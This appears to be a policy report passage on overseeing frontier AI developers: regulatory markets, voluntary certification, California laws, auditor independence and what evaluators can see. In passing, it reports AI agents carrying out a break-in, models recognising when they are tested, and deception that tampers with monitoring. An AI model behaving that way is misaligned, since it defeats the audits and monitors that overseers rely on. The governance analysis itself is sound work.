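The experts left one of the most important decisions, the criteria for acceptable risk, to each company that signs. What a rule lets developers decide therefore matters, as well as who drafted it. A developer can have more power under an independently drafted rule that lets it choose its own limit than under an industry draft that sets a strict one.

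Congress could use developers' knowledge while making their influence easier to see. It could ask them to draft a technical standard but require them to publish every version, say who asked for each change, and list the precautions they rejected, with each one's estimated cost. Officials could then compare isolation with monitoring before choosing, and a rival developer or an academic could challenge any estimate that looked too high.

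## Can independent evaluators share the work?

Officials lack some of the knowledge they need to write rules for frontier AI, and developers have a stake in what the rules require. An outside evaluator could in principle have that knowledge without having a stake. The September accord, the Illinois audit requirement and the FRONTIER Act all give evaluators a role. Evaluators can do several jobs, but most involve applying rules somebody else wrote.

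### Testing, auditing and setting the standard

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that its filter will stop people from getting help with a biological weapon. A tester tries to get round the filter and reports how often they succeed. An auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, such as running the tests before release and showing managers the results. A standard-setter decides how many attempts a test needs, how skilled the testers must be and how many failures are acceptable.

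If a law requires only "adequate" filters, whoever sets the standard is writing the rule. Until somebody chooses a number, a company whose filter lets through 4% of attempts can't know whether it is breaking the law. A Chinese standard for generative AI services requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. If the standards body lowered the first figure to 90%, some models that now fail would pass without any change to the regulation behind the standard.

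Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, object to leaving such choices to private bodies. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Their main example is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees consist mostly of engineers employed by the companies that will use the standards. The public has to buy the standards, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 on AI.

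They accept that engineers could write safety standards for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But they think many decisions about AI involve values on which people disagree, so someone accountable to voters should make them. People also disagree about catastrophic risks. Hardly anyone is in favour of epidemics, just as no one wanted boilers to explode, but people differ on how much delay they would accept to make an epidemic slightly less likely.

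### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want to use private expertise while leaving the goals to government. Their proposal, which they first published in 2019, works in four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, as a number or a general principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, after they show that their methods can achieve the outcome.
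3. Every developer has to buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The private regulators could impose requirements and collect fines. They would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on safety, because they would all have to achieve the outcome the government set. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition would draw money and engineers into inventing better methods of oversight, such as software that continuously monitors a company's systems. They don't expect governments to invent these methods themselves.

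One of their examples is a market for testing whether models could help people make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would grant licences to companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model was not vulnerable to this kind of misuse. At first the experts would judge each application against that general principle, and they could add more specific requirements as they learned.

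It is hard for a government to judge regulators by outcomes when the outcome is a catastrophe. With self-driving cars, it can count accidents and see which regulator's clients have too many. But suppose one regulator's clients have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and another's have a 0.2% chance. After ten years without one, officials would still know almost nothing about which regulator was doing a worse job. The experts would have to judge the tests instead, and by deciding what "high confidence" means, they would help decide how much risk the public bears. They would need to publish their reasons and answer to elected officials, or the problem that Hadfield and Clark see in private standards bodies would return.

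The frontier industry may also be too small for a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies can't support a competitive market of regulators. Part of the proposal's appeal is that a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but there are only about five frontier developers. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for the banks, hospitals and carmakers that use AI than for the companies that train frontier models.

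The government would still need its own experts under this scheme. Hadfield and Clark warn about the credit rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had protection from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally oversaw them. A private regulator that sells its services to developers could also help them cheat, and officials would have to understand the work well enough to notice.

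### Optional certification

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this idea but would let developers decide whether to take part. Under the proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers that meet them and audit those developers every year. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort suits (civil claims for harm) over customers' misuse of their models.

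A developer would lose this protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The protection would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models, so it would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by Hugging Face. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose protection. This would give a careful developer a reason to avoid a lenient body, because another client's accident could expose it to lawsuits too. But if one body had certified three of the five leading developers, the commission might hesitate to remove protection from most of the industry at once.

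Ball prefers this to a central regulator partly because of who would lobby it. Developers would lobby it, and so would lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens. These workers might ask for a rule that a licensed professional must review anything an AI produces in their field. Ball thinks legislatures should settle these conflicts openly rather than leave them to an agency that is supposed to be technical.

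Ball also has practical objections. Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may underfund them even when both parties support their work. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had bipartisan support but, according to Ball, has too little funding and uses outdated computer systems. Companies might also share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that could use it against them.

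The argument about lobbying is strongest against an agency with power over every use of AI. An agency limited to catastrophic risk could do little for a lawyer who wanted protection from competition. Ball's own commission could also suffer from lobbying and a lack of money, though Ball tries to limit the risk of lobbying by giving the commission narrow powers and no general authority to write rules.

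Protection from lawsuits might also leave some victims with nobody to sue, such as a hospital attacked by an anonymous criminal using a certified model. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since people defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. Ball also suggests compromises, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage, or presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care but letting victims prove otherwise.

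A voluntary scheme may also fail to attract developers when the precautions are expensive. In the earlier example, the company worth $100 billion that skipped a worthwhile precaution expected to pay victims at most $0.2 billion a year, so protection from lawsuits over that risk is worth no more than that to it. If a certifier demanded the precaution, which costs $0.5 billion a year, the company would save money by staying out. Certification might still win it customers, and Ball expects reputation to matter a lot to businesses that buy AI. Unless that benefit covered the difference, the scheme would fail to secure the precaution for the same reason liability did.

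### What California has enacted

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405. When State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, it was much like Ball's plan. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify developers that chose to apply, and could have withdrawn that approval. A certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

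The 2025 version of AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law. It would also have let the public report misconduct and limited auditors from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited.

Legislators often change bills substantially before passing them, so these early versions are a guide to the sponsors' aims but not to the duties now in force. The effect of SB 813 depends heavily on whether its final wording still helps certified developers in court, and on which public body can remove a careless certifier. AB 1405 matters most where another law requires an audit, because registering auditors does not itself require developers to hire one.

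### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Suppose it earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. A harsh report could cost it $5 million, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may also fear losing access to future models, and cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

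Financial auditing has a rule of thumb that a firm's independence is in doubt if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator with equal income from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. There are too few frontier developers for that, so the evaluator would need either other work or a higher limit.

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from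 a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some measurements. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles of soot and dust, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as policy.

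This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. The experiment changed all of these together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI, because an evaluator who wants another contract has much the same incentives as an auditor in Gujarat.

AI evaluations are harder to replicate than pollution readings. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable reading, while two competent evaluators may reach different conclusions about a model because they used different tools or instructions. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialised. Apollo Research mainly studies deception, for example, and SecureBio assesses biological risks, so choosing between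 them at random would make little sense. Finally, honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the plants. An honest report on a frontier model would achieve less under a law that let the developer ignore it.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied how a government should pay private regulators, using a model in which companies and regulators gradually adopt whichever strategies work best for them. They found it "alarmingly easy" to choose incentives that fail, including the obvious choice of a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour.

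Suppose careful monitoring costs a regulator $3 million a year, and the government pays it $10 million if it catches a reckless company. Companies behave well when they know their regulator is careful, so a careful regulator catches nobody and loses $3 million. It would do better to stop monitoring, and its clients could then be reckless.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every year except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With the same invented figures, a careful regulator earns $7 million, which is the $10 million payment minus the $3 million cost of being careful. A careless one keeps the full $10 million unless the government discovers what it missed. The careful regulator earns more on average only if the government discovers more than 30% of such failures. The result is theoretical, but it fits the evidence from Gujarat, where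 technicians rechecked the auditors' measurements.

Someone other than the developer could also pay for evaluations. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, though they say there is too little evidence to recommend one. An insurer that would have to pay after an accident wants an accurate report, but many insurers have been reluctant to cover AI. A levy would be easier to start. If the leading developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, enough for 20 evaluations costing $5 million each.

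### What an evaluator gets to see

An independent evaluator can still miss a danger if the developer shows it too little. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify. The table summarises them, with the paper's very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
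| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
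| 3. High | Several years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips themselves, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When it appeared in January 2026, third-level audits were very difficult at best, and fourth-level audits were not yet possible. The accord's signatories have promised outside audits without naming a level, so a company could keep that promise with either a three-week audit of a single product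 or a year-long audit of the whole company.

Looking at the whole company matters because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. A company might have a well-protected public product and a riskier internal model with access to more tools. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products in June would have been unlikely to notice the warning signs in its internal hacking tests.

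METR and Redwood Research's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much more evaluators can learn with inside access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked inside OpenAI and could study the agents' messages and reasoning, which outsiders can't see by testing a public product.

But three people working ten hours a day for six days have only 180 hours, or about nine seconds for each of the more than 70,000 messages and files, so they could not have read everything closely. They also had to explain only one incident, which is a much narrower task than auditing a company. They had no legal right to be there. An outside evaluator could not have demanded these records in late May, when an investigation might have prevented the attack.

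Most evaluators have much less access than this. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most could use a model only as an ordinary customer does. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when these evaluators tested, what they examined and what they published. Brundage and colleagues recommend replacing these contracts with standard terms. They also recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do in some cases.

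Companies have good reason to protect trade secrets and model weights, but they can do so without keeping auditors out. Auditors could work on company premises, or companies could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team. METR tried a version of this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted text and could then state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

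### Too few people, classified information and weak tests

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI for safety at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. If a law suddenly required thorough audits of every developer, companies might get superficial ones. The EU's code of practice deals with the shortage by requiring outside evaluation only when a company can find qualified evaluators. This is realistic, but a company could avoid the requirement by not searching very hard. A legislature could begin with moderate audits of the few leading developers and extend the duty as the profession grows.

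Governments could also do more of the testing themselves. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors because they think governments struggle to hire specialists and adapt quickly, and because private auditors would spread power over AI among more institutions. Some of these researchers work for organisations that would gain business from this arrangement. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo Research have together, so governments can build some testing capacity. The argument about spreading power is better, because a president who controlled every evaluator could punish a disfavoured company or protect a favoured one.

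Evaluators without security clearances can't see classified information about which attacks hostile states are planning, so they might test a model thoroughly against the wrong threat. The simplest solution is for government staff to run the classified tests while private evaluators examine everything else, including whether the company followed its own procedures. A few private evaluators with clearances could work with both groups, so that weaknesses found in classified tests lead to changes in the company's safeguards.

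The hardest problem is that the tests are immature, because more money and access would not fix that quickly. Models can recognise when they are being tested, so even an honest, well-funded evaluator may reach the wrong conclusion. Evaluators need freedom to try new methods, but that freedom makes their results harder to compare and lets developers look for the evaluator with the easiest tests. A fixed test avoids both problems, but developers may train their models to pass it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state how confident the auditors are and which assumptions they made. A favourable conclusion would lapse if the company changed the model or its safeguards enough to make those assumptions false.

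The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the firms that audit American public companies. An AI version would be a non-profit able to pay more than the government. It would set standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access as the first. This would let specialists draft the technical detail while publicly accountable officials keep the final decision.

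Such a board could also assign evaluators to developers and pay them from an industry levy, so that developers could not choose lenient ones. But officials with influence over the board might then send the harshest evaluator to a company they disliked. The board could reduce that risk by publishing a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of test and choosing from it at random. If only one organisation were qualified, random selection would be impossible, but the developer still could not dismiss the evaluator for a critical report.
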